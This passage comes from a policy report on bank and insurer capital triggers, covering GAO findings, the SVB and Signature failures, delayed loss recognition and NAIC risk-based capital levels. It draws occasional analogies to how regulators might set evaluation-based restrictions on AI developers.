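The last row shows that supervisors largely obeyed the closure rule. The average failing bank had negative capital even in its own accounts before the law, but still had a little capital afterwards. However, the FDIC lost more per dollar of the failed banks' assets after the law than before it.

The gain from closing banks sooner was tiny compared with the losses hidden in their accounts. Balla and colleagues report that a failed bank's assets were typically worth 75 to 85 percent of their recorded value. Suppose a failed bank records $100 million of assets that are really worth $80 million. If its capital ratio is 1.5 percent, it owes $98.5 million and falls $18.5 million short. If the ratio is −1.5 percent, it owes $101.5 million and falls $21.5 million short. Closing it at the higher ratio saves $3 million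 and leaves most of the loss in place. (This ignores the cost of closure and anything a buyer would pay for the bank's branches and customers.)

The reason losses rose is less clear. Construction and land development loans were an obvious possible cause, since they had grown from 4 to 22 percent of the assets of banks that went on to fail. To check, Balla and colleagues studied established banks with less than $50 billion in assets, using a lower limit for the earlier period. They estimated how banks' finances just before each crisis, and later falls in house prices and rises in unemployment in their states, predicted failures and losses. They then swapped the conditions of the two periods.

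Differences in the economy and in banks' balance sheets did not explain the increase in losses. The average loss in the later period, counting each bank equally, was 28.6 percent. The model predicted 30.4 percent with the milder economy of the earlier crisis and 37.1 percent with the balance sheets of 1985. Something else must have raised losses, perhaps a shortage of buyers for failed banks' assets. The higher loss rate is therefore not evidence that the law made failures more expensive, but it is hard to argue that the law made them noticeably cheaper.

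### Failures that the law may have prevented

The loss figures in a study of failed banks leave out any bank that survived a recession because the threat of restrictions led it to raise capital. Aggarwal and Jacques found signs that the threat had this effect on banks' capital in the early 1990s. FDIC officials also told GAO that banks often hold more capital than their category requires, to avoid mandatory action.

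Balla and colleagues offer some support for this defence. Average capital in their sample rose from about 8.5 percent of assets in 1985 to 11 percent in 2006. They estimate that 2.5 percentage points of extra capital would have cut the failure rate from 5.7 to 3.6 percent in the earlier crisis, but only from 4.7 to 4.1 percent in the later one.

The economy mattered more than either. An estimated 11.6 percent of the banks of 1985 would have failed under the conditions of 2007 to 2013, according to the model. The crisis was therefore a severe test, and it could well have cost the fund more if banks had not been stronger.

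It is uncertain how much of the credit belongs to section 38. The international Basel rules raised capital requirements at about the same time, and after 2008 the government supported banks through rescue programs. Balla and colleagues can't fully separate these effects. Prompt corrective action may have reduced the number of failures without much reducing the cost of each one.

Regulators also valued the closure deadline for practical reasons. State officials under pressure to keep a bank open could point to the federal rule. The 90 days gave potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank's assets, which FDIC staff said led to higher bids. But some industry representatives thought the prospect of closure scared off investors who might have rescued a bank. One group complained that the law made banks preserve capital in a recession instead of using it to absorb losses.

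The FDIC objected that GAO's results depended heavily on the years it had chosen. GAO replied that the law matters most during a period of widespread distress. GAO's reply seems right, though a study that ended in September 2010 was bound to find few recoveries.

### How long supervisors knew

A late trigger would matter less if supervisors used their other powers early, and they usually had enough information to do so. GAO examined 252 banks that failed between January 2008 and September 2010 and found that 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list at some point in their last two years. The median time from joining the list to failure was 631 days (about 21 months).

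Examiners' ratings provided somewhat less warning. Of 292 failed banks, 76 percent had received a 3 on at least one component of their CAMELS rating, a median of 459 days before failure. But 65 percent skipped an overall rating of 3, often by dropping straight from 2 to 4. Supervisors typically take informal action at 3, such as an unpublished memorandum of understanding with the bank's board, and formal action at 4. Banks that skipped the 3 therefore missed the stage at which supervisors were most likely to take informal action.

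GAO also studied reviews, mostly by inspectors general, of 136 failed banks to see when supervisors first took enforcement action. The table counts formal and informal actions but leaves out prompt corrective action.

| No enforcement action until | Banks that failed from January 2008 to June 2009 | Banks that failed after June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less before failure | 28% | 8% |
| 180 days or less before failure | 50% | 22% |

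Supervisors seem to have learned from the early failures, though some of the improvement might have occurred because the banks that failed later had been visibly weak for longer. The Federal Reserve disputed the finding that its enforcement had been inconsistent, but GAO found examples of late action at every regulator.

One unnamed bank in GAO's case studies was placed on a watch list at the end of 2007. Its overall rating worsened from 2 to 4 in December 2008, and the first enforcement action followed in June 2009. Three months later the bank was undercapitalized, and it eventually failed. An earlier trigger might have forced action in 2008, but the capital threshold was only part of the problem, because the supervisor already had 18 months' warning and the legal power to act.

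### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

In March 2023 two much larger banks failed within days of each other. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $209 billion of assets. Signature Bank, a New York property lender that had also attracted deposits from cryptocurrency businesses, had about $110 billion. That month the FDIC estimated that SVB's failure would cost the insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's would cost it $2.5 billion.

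From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent among 19 similar banks. Much of the money for this growth came from deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. SVB had invested in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose, much as the thrifts' mortgages had around 1980.

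Capital ratios gave no warning that Signature and SVB would fail. Signature's common equity tier 1 capital ratio was 10 percent at the end of 2022, above the 6.5 percent threshold for a well-capitalized bank. SVB's parent company reported 12 percent on the same measure, above the average for groups of its size.

But examiners had been criticizing both banks for years. The history below comes from GAO's preliminary 2023 review, *Bank Regulation*, and its fuller 2024 report. An urgent finding is one that required the bank's immediate attention.

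| Year | SVB, supervised by the Federal Reserve | Signature, supervised by the FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10 findings | Recommendations on liquidity stress tests and emergency funding, still open in 2023 |
| 2019 | 14 findings | Liquidity rating cut from 2 to 3, with 18 new liquidity recommendations |
| 2020 | 9 findings, 2 of them urgent | No new findings on liquidity or risk management |
| 2021 | 19 findings, 5 of them urgent | 12 recommendations on the bank's use of financial models |
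| 2022 | 15 findings, 6 of them urgent; rating downgraded in June | 4 recommendations on governance, with some examinations unfinished |
| 2023 | Failed on 10 March | Enforcement action on 11 March; failed on 12 March |

Silicon Valley Bank had about three times as many supervisory concerns as the average bank in its supervisory group. In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in how it tested and planned for a loss of funding. Yet the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated it satisfactory until June 2022. Work on an informal enforcement action began in July or August of that year (GAO's two reports differ) and was still unfinished when the bank failed about seven months later.

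The final run on SVB was extremely fast, so the useful time to intervene was probably 2021 or earlier, while the bank was still growing. Limits on growth, or an order to find more stable funding, could have made it smaller and less fragile then, but wouldn't have helped much in the last week.

### Late triggers and slow supervisors

The capital trigger and the supervisors both failed in 2023, but the two failures need different remedies. The trigger would not have helped even an ideal supervisor, because neither bank's capital fell far enough in time to set it off. Raising the thresholds by a percentage point or two would not have changed this.

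The Federal Reserve's enforcement procedures also contributed to the slow response. According to GAO, they listed ten factors for examiners to weigh before recommending enforcement, including the number and importance of a bank's unresolved problems, but did not say how many problems would justify action. Officials defended this as letting examiners adapt to each bank. Examiners generally told GAO that the procedures were clear, although one wanted guidance on what to do when a bank had fixed only part of a problem.

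Section 38 lets the FDIC reclassify a bank that fails to correct a poor liquidity rating. Signature received such a rating in 2019, so the FDIC apparently could have moved it down to adequately capitalized. This would have had few consequences, but it would have been a stronger signal than another recommendation.

In August 2023 the FDIC told examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious finding was repeated or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Examiners who decide not to escalate must explain why in writing. At Signature, examiners would have had to consider enforcement as early as 2019. GAO pointed out that they could still have decided against it, and the FDIC said it planned to make escalation the expected response.

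This kind of trigger requires the supervisor to know only that it told the bank to fix something and that the bank has not done so, not how close the bank is to failure. A regulator of AI developers could use the same rule for an inadequate safeguard or a badly designed test, even if nobody agreed on how to measure the model's danger. The main weakness is that examiners might write fewer or vaguer findings to avoid starting the clock.

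### GAO's proposal for noncapital triggers

GAO wants Congress to require regulators to act on signs of trouble besides low capital. It has recommended some form of this since 1991, when it called the idea a "tripwire" approach.

GAO's 2011 report tested whether early warning signs would have predicted bank failures. It used measures that researchers had identified in the 1990s, covering capital, earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities and unstable funding, and added an index of how concentrated a bank's lending was. The average bank had about a 2.8 percent chance of failing within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised that chance to 7.8 percent, and a similar increase in loan concentration raised it to 3.7 percent.

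The combined model also flagged banks that the capital trigger had missed. Its estimated chance of failure within a year, as of early 2008, averaged about 20 percent for banks that later failed without first becoming undercapitalized, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. GAO appears to have fitted it to data from the same crisis, so the model's predictions would probably have been less accurate in real time.

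Even if a bank's estimated 20 percent chance of failure is correct, about four out of five such banks would survive the year. Closing them all would be absurd, but requiring them to stop growing for a few quarters might be reasonable. Early triggers therefore fit best with mild restrictions, and harsher restrictions should wait for stronger evidence.

GAO surveyed 29 specialists from regulators, industry and research, and 23 wanted to modify prompt corrective action. They most favoured adjusting the capital thresholds for each bank's risks, raising all the thresholds, and adding another trigger. Of the 28 who gave a view on a trigger based on asset quality, 26 thought it would help.

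A trigger based on examiners' ratings of management would be late whenever those ratings were late, and examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory until nine months before the bank failed. A trigger based on growth would have acted much sooner. For instance, a limit of twice the median growth of similar banks would have caught both SVB and Signature by the end of 2021. But it would also have restricted some healthy banks that were growing simply because they were winning customers, and it would miss a slow-growing bank with bad loans.

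In 2011, GAO recommended that the agencies consider noncapital triggers. The agencies set up a working group in 2013 and raised some capital thresholds that year, but they were still discussing noncapital triggers in June 2015. GAO nevertheless marked the recommendation as implemented, because it had asked them only to consider the triggers. Federal Reserve officials later admitted to GAO that they had not carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. FDIC officials thought the triggers would cost little to introduce but worried, among other things, that the next crisis might have different causes.

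In March 2024 GAO took the proposal to Congress, which had not acted on it by February 2026. The Federal Reserve had agreed to set clearer criteria for escalation, but in August 2026, more than three years after SVB failed, its staff said they were still evaluating the procedures.

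## Why capital ratios fall after a bank is already insolvent

A loan loss lowers a bank's capital ratio only when the bank records it. This step, called loss recognition, can come months or years after the borrowers get into trouble, and until then the bank reports capital it no longer has. Accounting rules cause part of the delay, and the bank's own choices cause much of the rest.

### How a loan loss reaches the accounts

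Banks record most loan losses before they write off the loans. A bank keeps an allowance for loans it expects to go bad. Each addition to the allowance, called a provision, is an expense that reduces the bank's profit and capital. When the bank later writes off a loan, it deducts the loss from the allowance, so its capital stays the same. When the capital ratio falls therefore depends mostly on when the bank makes the provision.

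Until recently, US banks followed the incurred-loss rule, under which a bank made a provision only once a loss was probable, given what had already happened by the date of the accounts. Suppose a bank lent $100 million to property developers and expected from experience to lose $3 million of it eventually. It would record no loss on the day it made the loans, and still none if it came to expect a recession, because the rule considered only events that had already happened. The bank would start making provisions when, say, some of the developers missed payments.

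The newer expected-loss rule, usually called CECL (for current expected credit losses), requires the bank to estimate the losses over a loan's whole life as soon as it makes the loan. The bank in the example would record the $3 million on the first day and revise it as its forecasts changed. Most publicly traded banks came under the rule in January 2020, with an option to delay because of the pandemic, and the rest followed in 2023. (In its original form the rule also made banks count some losses twice when they bought another bank's loans. US standard-setters approved a correction in November 2025, according to Stein (2025), in *An end to CECL double-counting gives a tailwind to bank M&A*.)

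Both rules leave a lot to the bank's judgement, because managers decided when a loss had become probable under the old rule and now choose the forecast under the new one.

### A worked example

A bank has $100 million of loans, $93 million of deposits and $7 million of capital. After a property slump its loans are worth $92 million, so it is insolvent by $1 million, but it recognizes only $1.5 million of the $8 million loss each quarter. This example assumes the bank has no other income or costs. It also assumes the loans are mortgages that count at half their value in the risk-based ratios, so those ratios put the bank in the same categories as its leverage ratio.

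| End of quarter | Loans in the accounts ($ millions) | Reported capital ($ millions) | Reported capital ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | 7.0 | 7.0% | Well capitalized |
| 1 | 98.5 | 5.5 | 5.6% | Well capitalized |
| 2 | 97.0 | 4.0 | 4.1% | Adequately capitalized |
| 3 | 95.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalized |
| 4 | 94.0 | 1.0 | 1.1% | Critically undercapitalized |

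The bank is insolvent in every row. The first mandatory restrictions apply when its capital ratio falls below 4 percent, but that doesn't happen until the third quarter, when the ratio is already below 3 percent and the next level of restrictions applies. The 90-day period for closing the bank begins about a year after the loss.

Section 38 does little to restrict the bank in the meantime. The bank may grow, and at the end of the first quarter it could even pay its shareholders a dividend of $1.5 million, because after paying it the bank would still report $4 million of capital on $97 million of assets, or 4.1 percent. Other banking laws might prevent the payment. The dividend would leave the bank insolvent by $2.5 million instead of $1 million, at the insurer's expense.

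Raising the trigger to 5 percent would bring the restrictions forward by one quarter. Doubling the pace of loss recognition to $3 million a quarter would do the same, but the bank would then drop from adequately capitalized to critically undercapitalized in one step, and its supervisor would have no time to use the milder restrictions. If a bank has been hiding a large loss, recognizing it faster gets the bank closed sooner but doesn't make its decline more gradual.

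### How slowly banks recognized losses around 2008

Real banks seem to record losses more slowly than the one in the example. In *A Q-Theory of Banks*, Begenau, Bigio and colleagues (2024) studied publicly traded US bank holding companies from 1990 to 2021. They isolated falls in each company's share price that wider market movements could not explain, then tracked its accounts. When bad news cut the market value of a bank's equity by 1 percent, the equity in its accounts took ten quarters to fall by 0.5 percent.

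The gap between the market value and book value of these companies' equity was widest in the financial crisis. By the end of 2008, the market value had fallen by more than 54 percent after inflation in just over a year, while the book value looked almost unaffected. More than 90 percent of the companies still counted as well capitalized on their tier 1 ratio at the height of the crisis. The share close to the regulatory minimum didn't peak until early 2010, about two years after the crisis began.

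Share prices can fall just because investors are frightened, so the gap doesn't prove that the accounts were wrong. But Begenau and colleagues also found that banks with low market values relative to their accounts went on to earn less and tended to write off more loans. Investors had apparently noticed real losses that the accounts did not yet show.

Managers' choices explain some of the delay. Huizinga and Laeven's *Accounting discretion of banks during a financial crisis* (2009) found that the stock market discounted banks' real estate loans and mortgage securities much more than the banks did in their accounts. This comparison is rough because share prices also include the value of any government support that investors expect. Banks with large holdings of mortgage securities set aside less for bad loans, and distressed banks classified their securities in ways that made their accounts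 look better. The later version, *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis*, adds that banks overstated their regulatory capital and that bigger banks overvalued their real estate assets more. Leuz and colleagues (2020) likewise found that banks recognized loan losses late relative to what markets expected, and thought that banks' incentives played a key role.

Bushman and Williams (2012), in *Delayed Expected Loss Recognition and the Risk Profile of Banks*, measured delay without relying on share prices. They looked at loans on which borrowers had stopped paying, which banks have fairly little freedom to classify. A prompt bank makes provisions in the quarter when these loans increase or the quarter before, while a late bank makes most of its provisions afterwards. Using US data from the 1990s to 2009, they estimated how much current and future increases in these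 loans helped explain each bank's provisions, and split the banks into a prompt half and a late half.

Late banks carry a backlog of unrecognized losses into each new period, so part of their reported capital is already lost and cannot absorb new losses. When the economy was growing, late banks' provisions responded more strongly than prompt banks' to the previous quarter's surprises, which is consistent with working through a backlog. In recessions this extra response was twice as large. The backlog therefore reached the accounts fastest when new capital was hardest to find, and late banks faced a higher risk of a severe contraction in their assets. Bushman and Williams acknowledge that this is an association, though it held after they controlled for the banks' mix of loans, funding and risk.

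Delaying the recognition of losses may also have made regulators less likely to intervene. Gallemore studied US commercial banks during the 2007 to 2009 crisis and found that regulators intervened less at banks that delayed recognition more. These banks may have differed in other ways, but the finding is consistent with regulators using reported capital to decide when to intervene.

### Whether the expected-loss rule brought recognition forward

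The expected-loss rule seems to have made provisions earlier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Current Expected Credit Losses (CECL) Standard and Banks' Information Production* that provisions at banks that adopted the rule became timelier and tracked future local economic conditions better, especially at larger banks and those that had spent more on data systems and staff. A thesis by Jia found an improvement among banks that adopted the rule voluntarily during the pandemic, with larger gains at riskier banks. Banks that volunteered may have been unusually good at estimating losses, but the result for riskier banks is encouraging because supervisors most need to catch those.

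But early estimates of losses can also be wrong. According to *Current expected credit loss model adoption* (2025), banks under the new rule made larger provisions than other banks early in the pandemic, then smaller or negative ones as the outlook improved and they reversed their earlier estimates. A bank near a capital threshold could have faced restrictions because of expected losses that never occurred.

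The banks' trade association had argued in ABA Banking Journal (2022) that even professional forecasters have failed to predict turns in the economy, and that their errors make provisions volatile. It also disputed the claim that the rule had made banks' estimates more responsive during the pandemic. The association has an interest in lower provisions, but the reversals partly support its complaint about forecasts.

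Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (2023), in *CECL*, treat this as a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness. In their model, the expected-loss rule has the benefit of earlier corrective action in bad times. But banks anticipate this when they lend and may respond by making safer or riskier loans, so whether the rule helps overall depends partly on which they choose.

The rule also does not prevent a bank from choosing a convenient forecast. *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that banks had concealed losses on commercial property loans by giving struggling borrowers more time, known as "extend-and-pretend". Weaker banks and banks under lenient state supervisors did this more. The rule's main test so far has been a pandemic in which the feared losses mostly did not occur, so it is unclear how well the rule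 would work in a long slump.

### Losses on bonds that a bank intends to keep

The expected-loss rule covers only borrowers' failure to repay, not losses from rising interest rates, such as those on the thrifts' old mortgages. If a bank pays $100 for a ten-year government bond that yields 2 percent and market rates then rise to 5 percent, the bond's market price falls to about $77. A bank that has classified the bond as held to maturity still records it at about $100, on the reasoning that the government will eventually repay the $100.

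This is fine if the bank can hold the bond until it matures. But it may have to pay depositors 5 percent in the meantime, and if they leave, it may have to sell the bond for $77. A bank can instead classify a bond as available for sale and report it at its market price. In 2023, though, most US banks could also leave unrealized losses on these bonds out of their regulatory capital.

*Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much the rise in interest rates had reduced the value of US banks' assets. The paper took the maturities of each bank's loans and securities from its regulatory reports and assumed that they had lost as much value as government bonds of similar maturity, with an adjustment for mortgages. By the first quarter of 2023, the banks' assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed, a loss equal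 to 96 percent of all the capital in the banking system before rates began to rise. The average bank had lost about 10 percent of the value of its assets, and the worst-hit 5 percent of banks had lost around 20 percent.

The exact figure depends on assumptions, especially about how early borrowers repay. A more cautious version of the calculation still gave more than $1 trillion, and Jiang and colleagues cite other researchers' estimates of $1.1 trillion and $1.75 trillion. Even the lowest of these estimates is close to half the banking system's capital. Interest rate hedges would not have changed the result much, because they covered only about 6 percent of banks' assets.

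Silicon Valley Bank was in much the same position as the insolvent bank in the worked example. Amit Seru, a co-author of the paper, gives a simplified calculation in slides for ABFER, an Asian finance research group. The bank had about $200 billion of assets, whose value fell by roughly 3.8 percent for each percentage point that interest rates rose, so a 3-point rise cost it $22.8 billion. A small gain on its debts reduced the net loss to $21 billion, which still exceeded its $15 billion of equity.

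More than 500 banks had lost a larger share of their assets' value than Silicon Valley Bank, and most of them survived. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to deposits. When market rates rise, a bank that still pays depositors very little earns more on their money, which may offset the loss on its bonds. The bank loses those earnings if the depositors leave, so its solvency can depend on whether uninsured depositors run. At Silicon Valley Bank, uninsured deposits funded 78 percent of assets.

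Banks still have large unrecognized losses. FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* (2026) puts them at $325.1 billion on securities alone, up from $306.1 billion a quarter earlier. These figures exclude loans, so they aren't comparable with the $2.2 trillion. FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* attributes $98.7 billion of the earlier total to securities available for sale, so about two-thirds of those losses were on securities held to maturity.

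### Whether to use market values instead

Benston and Kaufman's original plan would have measured capital at market prices. The insolvent bank in the worked example would have reported negative capital immediately, and Silicon Valley Bank would have reached the closure trigger well before its depositors ran. Most loans have no market price, so someone would have to estimate one. But an estimate like Jiang and colleagues' requires only public reports and bond prices.

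Market values are volatile, however. If the closure rule had used them in early 2023 and counted deposits at the full amount owed, supervisors would have had to close a large part of the US banking system. A year later, only a few of the banks that Jiang and colleagues considered at risk had failed. Government action helped, since the FDIC covered Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors and other banks could borrow against their bonds at full face value. Even so, closing all those banks would probably have done more damage than the failures did.

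Valuing assets at market prices can also force banks to sell them. For example, a bank that must keep a capital ratio of 5 percent might have $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital. If its assets lose $1 million in value, its remaining $4 million of capital supports only $80 million of assets, so it must sell $19 million of assets unless it can raise new capital. If it has to accept 2 percent less because it is selling quickly, it loses another $380,000 and has to sell more. When many banks sell at once, prices fall further and the losses spread to banks that were sound.

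Begenau and colleagues built a model to weigh the costs of recognizing losses earlier against the benefits. Delay lets a bank that has suffered a loss shrink slowly, which protects lending, but it also lets banks with large hidden losses take on too much risk. The best policy in the model is to recognize losses substantially faster and lower capital requirements slightly. Banks' average reported leverage barely changes in the model as the speed of recognition varies from 1 to 8 percent of hidden losses per quarter, even though their true leverage and risk of failure change greatly.

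Investors seem to have welcomed delay in recognizing losses during the financial crisis. Huizinga and Laeven found that when standard-setters relaxed the rules on market values, share prices rose at banks with large holdings of mortgage securities. Shareholders may have been relieved that the banks would avoid forced sales, or they may have expected supervisors to leave insolvent banks open for longer, which would benefit shareholders at the insurer's expense. Bushman (2016) considers it unresolved whether more transparency makes banks more or less stable.

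Market values, like the noncapital triggers that GAO proposed, therefore seem better suited to starting an examination or temporarily limiting growth and dividends than to closing a bank.

### When the firm controls the timing

A measure lags when the firm controls when losses are recorded in it. Managers at a weak bank can delay recording losses without stating anything false, because the rules let them judge when a loan has gone bad or whether they will keep a bond until it matures. They have the most reason to delay when the bank is close to a regulatory trigger, so the measure tends to be least reliable where the law depends on it. A bank has less control over when bond prices fall or borrowers miss payments, although it can postpone a missed payment by extending the loan.

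An AI developer has at least as much control over timing as a bank does if a restriction depends on the developer's own evaluations. It can schedule a test for next month, repeat one whose result looks odd, or treat a worrying score as provisional while it investigates. Each decision might be reasonable, but together they could delay a restriction for as long as a bank's decisions about provisions do. Fixed test dates, or a rule that a provisional result counts until the developer disproves it, would reduce that control. The developer would then sometimes face restrictions for a danger that turned out not to exist, much as some banks made provisions in 2020 for losses that never came.

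## How US insurers are restricted as risk-based capital falls

Soon after Congress passed the bank law, state regulators created a similar system of graduated restrictions for insurance companies. It accounts for each company's risks in more detail than the bank ratios do. It can also require action when an insurer's capital is falling quickly, even if it is not yet low. Either feature could in principle lead regulators to intervene earlier.

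The states supervise most US insurance, rather than the federal government. Their insurance commissioners agree on common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Before the 1990s, each state generally required every insurer to hold the same fixed minimum of capital, whatever its size or risks. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital* cites a count of 176 life and health insurers that became insolvent from 1975 to 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982.

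Commissioners had reasons to delay closing a weak insurer. In *NAIC Property/Casualty Insurance Company Risk-Based Capital Requirements*, the actuary Sholom Feldblum points out that closing a local insurer puts local people out of work. If the insurer fails later, a guaranty fund pays its policyholders and collects the money from all insurers doing business in the state, most of them based elsewhere. Feldblum considers this hesitancy a major reason for the risk-based capital requirements, which began with life insurers in 1993 and extended to property and casualty insurers (which cover homes, cars and legal liability) in 1994.

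### How the formula combines risks

The formula multiplies amounts in an insurer's accounts by factors that reflect their risk. In the original version for property and casualty insurers, the factor was zero for US government bonds, 0.3 percent for the safest other bonds, 15 percent for ordinary shares and 30 percent for bonds in or near default. The formula also accounts for the risk that claims will cost more than expected.

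Adding up all the charges would assume that everything goes wrong at once. The formula instead combines most of them under a square root. The blogger mattfarmeract gives a simplified version for life insurers:

Required capital = subsidiaries + business risk + √[(bonds + interest rates)² + shares² + insurance²]

Suppose a life insurer has these charges:

| Risk | Charge ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| Bond defaults | 40 |
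| Changes in interest rates | 20 |
| Falls in share prices | 30 |
| Higher claims than expected | 20 |
| Subsidiaries | 5 |
| General business risk | 5 |
| Simple total | 120 |

The charges for bonds and interest rates add up to $60 million. The square root of 60² + 30² + 20² is 70, and adding the last two charges brings required capital to $80 million, a third less than the $120 million sum of all the charges.

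The formula uses a square root because, when two risks are independent, the typical size of their combined loss grows with the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual losses. A stock market crash and an epidemic rarely happen together, so an insurer doesn't need enough capital for the worst of both. The formula adds bond and interest rate risks before squaring because it assumes that those losses do happen together.

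Under this method, the largest risk has the most effect on required capital. Another $10 million of bond charges would raise the example's required capital by $8.7 million, while another $10 million of insurance charges would raise it by $3.5 million. The assumption that risks are independent is probably weakest in a financial crisis, when share prices fall and companies default at the same time.

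### The four action levels

Half of the formula's result, or $40 million in the example, is the authorized control level. The other levels are multiples of it.

| Level | Capital as a share of the authorized control level | In the example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company action | Below 200% | Below $80 million | The insurer must submit a plan |
| Regulatory action | Below 150% | Below $60 million | The insurer must submit a plan, and the commissioner can order corrections |
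| Authorized control | Below 100% | Below $40 million | The commissioner may take over the insurer |
| Mandatory control | Below 70% | Below $28 million | The commissioner must take over the insurer |

At the first level, the insurer must submit a plan, and the commissioner only has to judge it. NAIC's *RBC Proposal Form* (2025) gives property and casualty insurers 45 days to submit the plan. A health insurer's plan must explain what went wrong, propose corrections and project the company's finances with and without them. The projection without corrections is useful because it makes managers estimate the cost of doing nothing. Section 38 automatically stops an undercapitalized bank from growing, but the insurance scheme doesn't automatically stop the insurer from doing so.

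The commissioner's duties at the second level are less clear. NAIC tells life insurers that the commissioner "will" issue a corrective order after an examination or analysis, but tells health insurers that the commissioner "may" do so. Feldblum considers all regulatory action at this level discretionary. He describes the whole system of levels as a compromise between regulators who wanted freedom and others who thought the law should force regulators to make unpleasant decisions. On his reading, the law forces them to act only at the last level.

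The levels were also a political compromise. In early 1993 the industry expected the authorized control level to be 50 percent of the formula's result, which would have exposed many companies to a takeover by regulators. The NAIC cut it to 40 percent, which roughly halved the number of companies at risk and reduced opposition, then restored 50 percent with a two-year phase-in. Bank regulators also began with thresholds that nearly every bank could meet, but the NAIC committed in advance to tightening its own. Starting with a lenient threshold and a commitment to tighten it might be a practical way to introduce restrictions on AI developers who would fight a strict initial threshold.

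Most insurers' capital ratios are far above the triggers. NAIC's *Aggregated P&C RBC Data* (2026) gives a median ratio of 1,183 percent for property and casualty insurers in 2025, almost six times the first trigger.

### The trend test

A life insurer with capital between 200 and 300 percent of its authorized control level must also pass a trend test, which asks whether another bad year would bring it close to the first trigger. The calculation uses the insurer's margin, meaning its capital minus its authorized control level:

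1. Find how much the margin has fallen since last year.
2. Find how much it has fallen over three years, and divide by three.
3. Subtract the larger figure from today's capital.
4. If the result is below 190 percent of the authorized control level, the insurer must submit a plan.

Suppose the insurer in the example had $120 million of capital three years ago, $106 million last year and $90 million now, while its authorized control level stayed at $40 million. Its margin fell by $16 million in the last year and by an average of $10 million a year over three years. Subtracting the larger figure, $16 million, from $90 million leaves $74 million, which is below the $76 million threshold. The insurer must submit a plan even though it is still $10 million above the ordinary trigger. If it had lost $14 million or less in the last year, it would not have needed to submit one.

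The rules for other insurers use the same 200 to 300 percent range but are based on current losses instead of past capital. A property and casualty insurer can trigger the test if its combined ratio exceeds 120 percent, meaning that claims and expenses exceed $120 for every $100 of premiums. For health insurers, the threshold is 105 percent.

This is the closest the ladder comes to a leading indicator, and it lets regulators catch substantially more insurers early. The table shows the NAIC figures for property and casualty insurers.

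| | 2025 | Sum of the annual counts, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend test only | 15 | 118 |
| Company action | 16 | 98 |
| Regulatory action | 8 | 50 |
| Authorized control | 5 | 23 |
| Mandatory control | 13 | 103 |

Over the six years, the trend test flagged more insurers than the ordinary first trigger. The value of the extra warnings is uncertain because the counts do not include how many of these insurers' finances would have worsened without a plan.

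The bottom row is less encouraging, with more insurers at the mandatory control level than at the two levels above it combined. The figures count an insurer again for each year it stays at a level, and some of those at the bottom may already be under a regulator's control. Still, the figures suggest that many insurers spend little time at the middle levels, much like the banks that skipped a capital category.

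The trend test can also miss a steep fall. If the life insurer in the example dropped from $200 million of capital to $124 million in a year, it would still be at 310 percent and exempt from the test. A second loss of the same size would leave it with $48 million, below the first two triggers. For an AI developer, a comparable test might be whether another jump in capability as large as the last would take its next model over a threshold. The test would need to apply however far below the threshold the current model was.

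### How well the ratio predicted failures

In *Insolvency Experience, Risk-Based Capital, and Prompt Corrective Action in Property-Liability Insurance*, Cummins, Harrington and Klein tested the property and casualty formula on insurers' accounts from 1989 to 1991, just before it took effect. Fewer than half of the insurers that later failed had ratios low enough to trigger company or regulatory action. Changing the weights of the risks and adding the insurer's size and form of ownership improved accuracy, but the predictions were noticeably worse for large insurers, whose failures cost the most.

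*Regulatory Solvency Prediction in Property-Liability Insurance* (Cummins, Grace and Phillips, 1998) examines how many failures the ratio would catch if regulators accepted a given number of false alarms. It compares insurers that failed within three years with more than 200 that survived. The table uses a cutoff that would wrongly flag 10 percent of the survivors.

| Year of accounts | Insurers that failed in the next three years | Share of failures caught |
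|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 44 | about 30% |
| 1991 | 48 | about 45% |
| 1992 | 27 | about 70% |

Even this would mean many false alarms. The NAIC calculated ratios for about 1,200 insurers. Applied to all of them in 1990, the cutoff would have caught about 13 of the 44 failures and flagged about 115 healthy companies. Like GAO's early warnings for banks, the cutoff is accurate enough to justify a mild step, such as asking for a plan, but not a takeover.

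Regulators already had a warning system called FAST, which scores an insurer on about 30 financial ratios. Insurers had allegedly learned to game an older system of 12 ratios with published acceptable ranges, so the NAIC kept the FAST scores secret and could change them. *Risk-Based Capital and Solvency Screening in Property-Liability Insurance* (Grace, Harrington and Klein, 1998) found that FAST identified weak insurers better than the capital ratio did, but found limited evidence that using both worked better than using FAST alone.

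That comparison favoured FAST, because the NAIC had tuned its scores to failures that had already happened. Cummins, Grace and Phillips corrected for this by using only the 19 ratios that had been in FAST throughout. FAST still predicted failures better than the capital ratio, and adding the capital ratio to it didn't improve the predictions. Their own simulation, which projected each insurer's cash flows for 20 years under seven economic scenarios, generally improved the predictions further. But the capital ratio identified more failures than the simulation in one of the three years.

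Feldblum reports that Vincent Laurenzano, who led the NAIC group that developed the formula, defended it by saying it was never meant to predict failure. The ratio sets a legal minimum and gives the commissioner authority to intervene, while regulators use FAST to decide which companies to examine first. According to NAIC (2021), most regulators act before an insurer falls below the required capital, usually on the ground that its finances are hazardous.

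This division of labour seems sensible, because a secret score that changes every year is hard to game but would be an unfair basis for seizing a company, while a published formula is fairer but easier to prepare for. AI regulators could likewise keep some tests secret for screening and attach automatic restrictions only to published ones. The insurance system still depends on regulators choosing to act on early warnings, because action becomes mandatory only much later.

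### Why a finer formula still missed weak insurers

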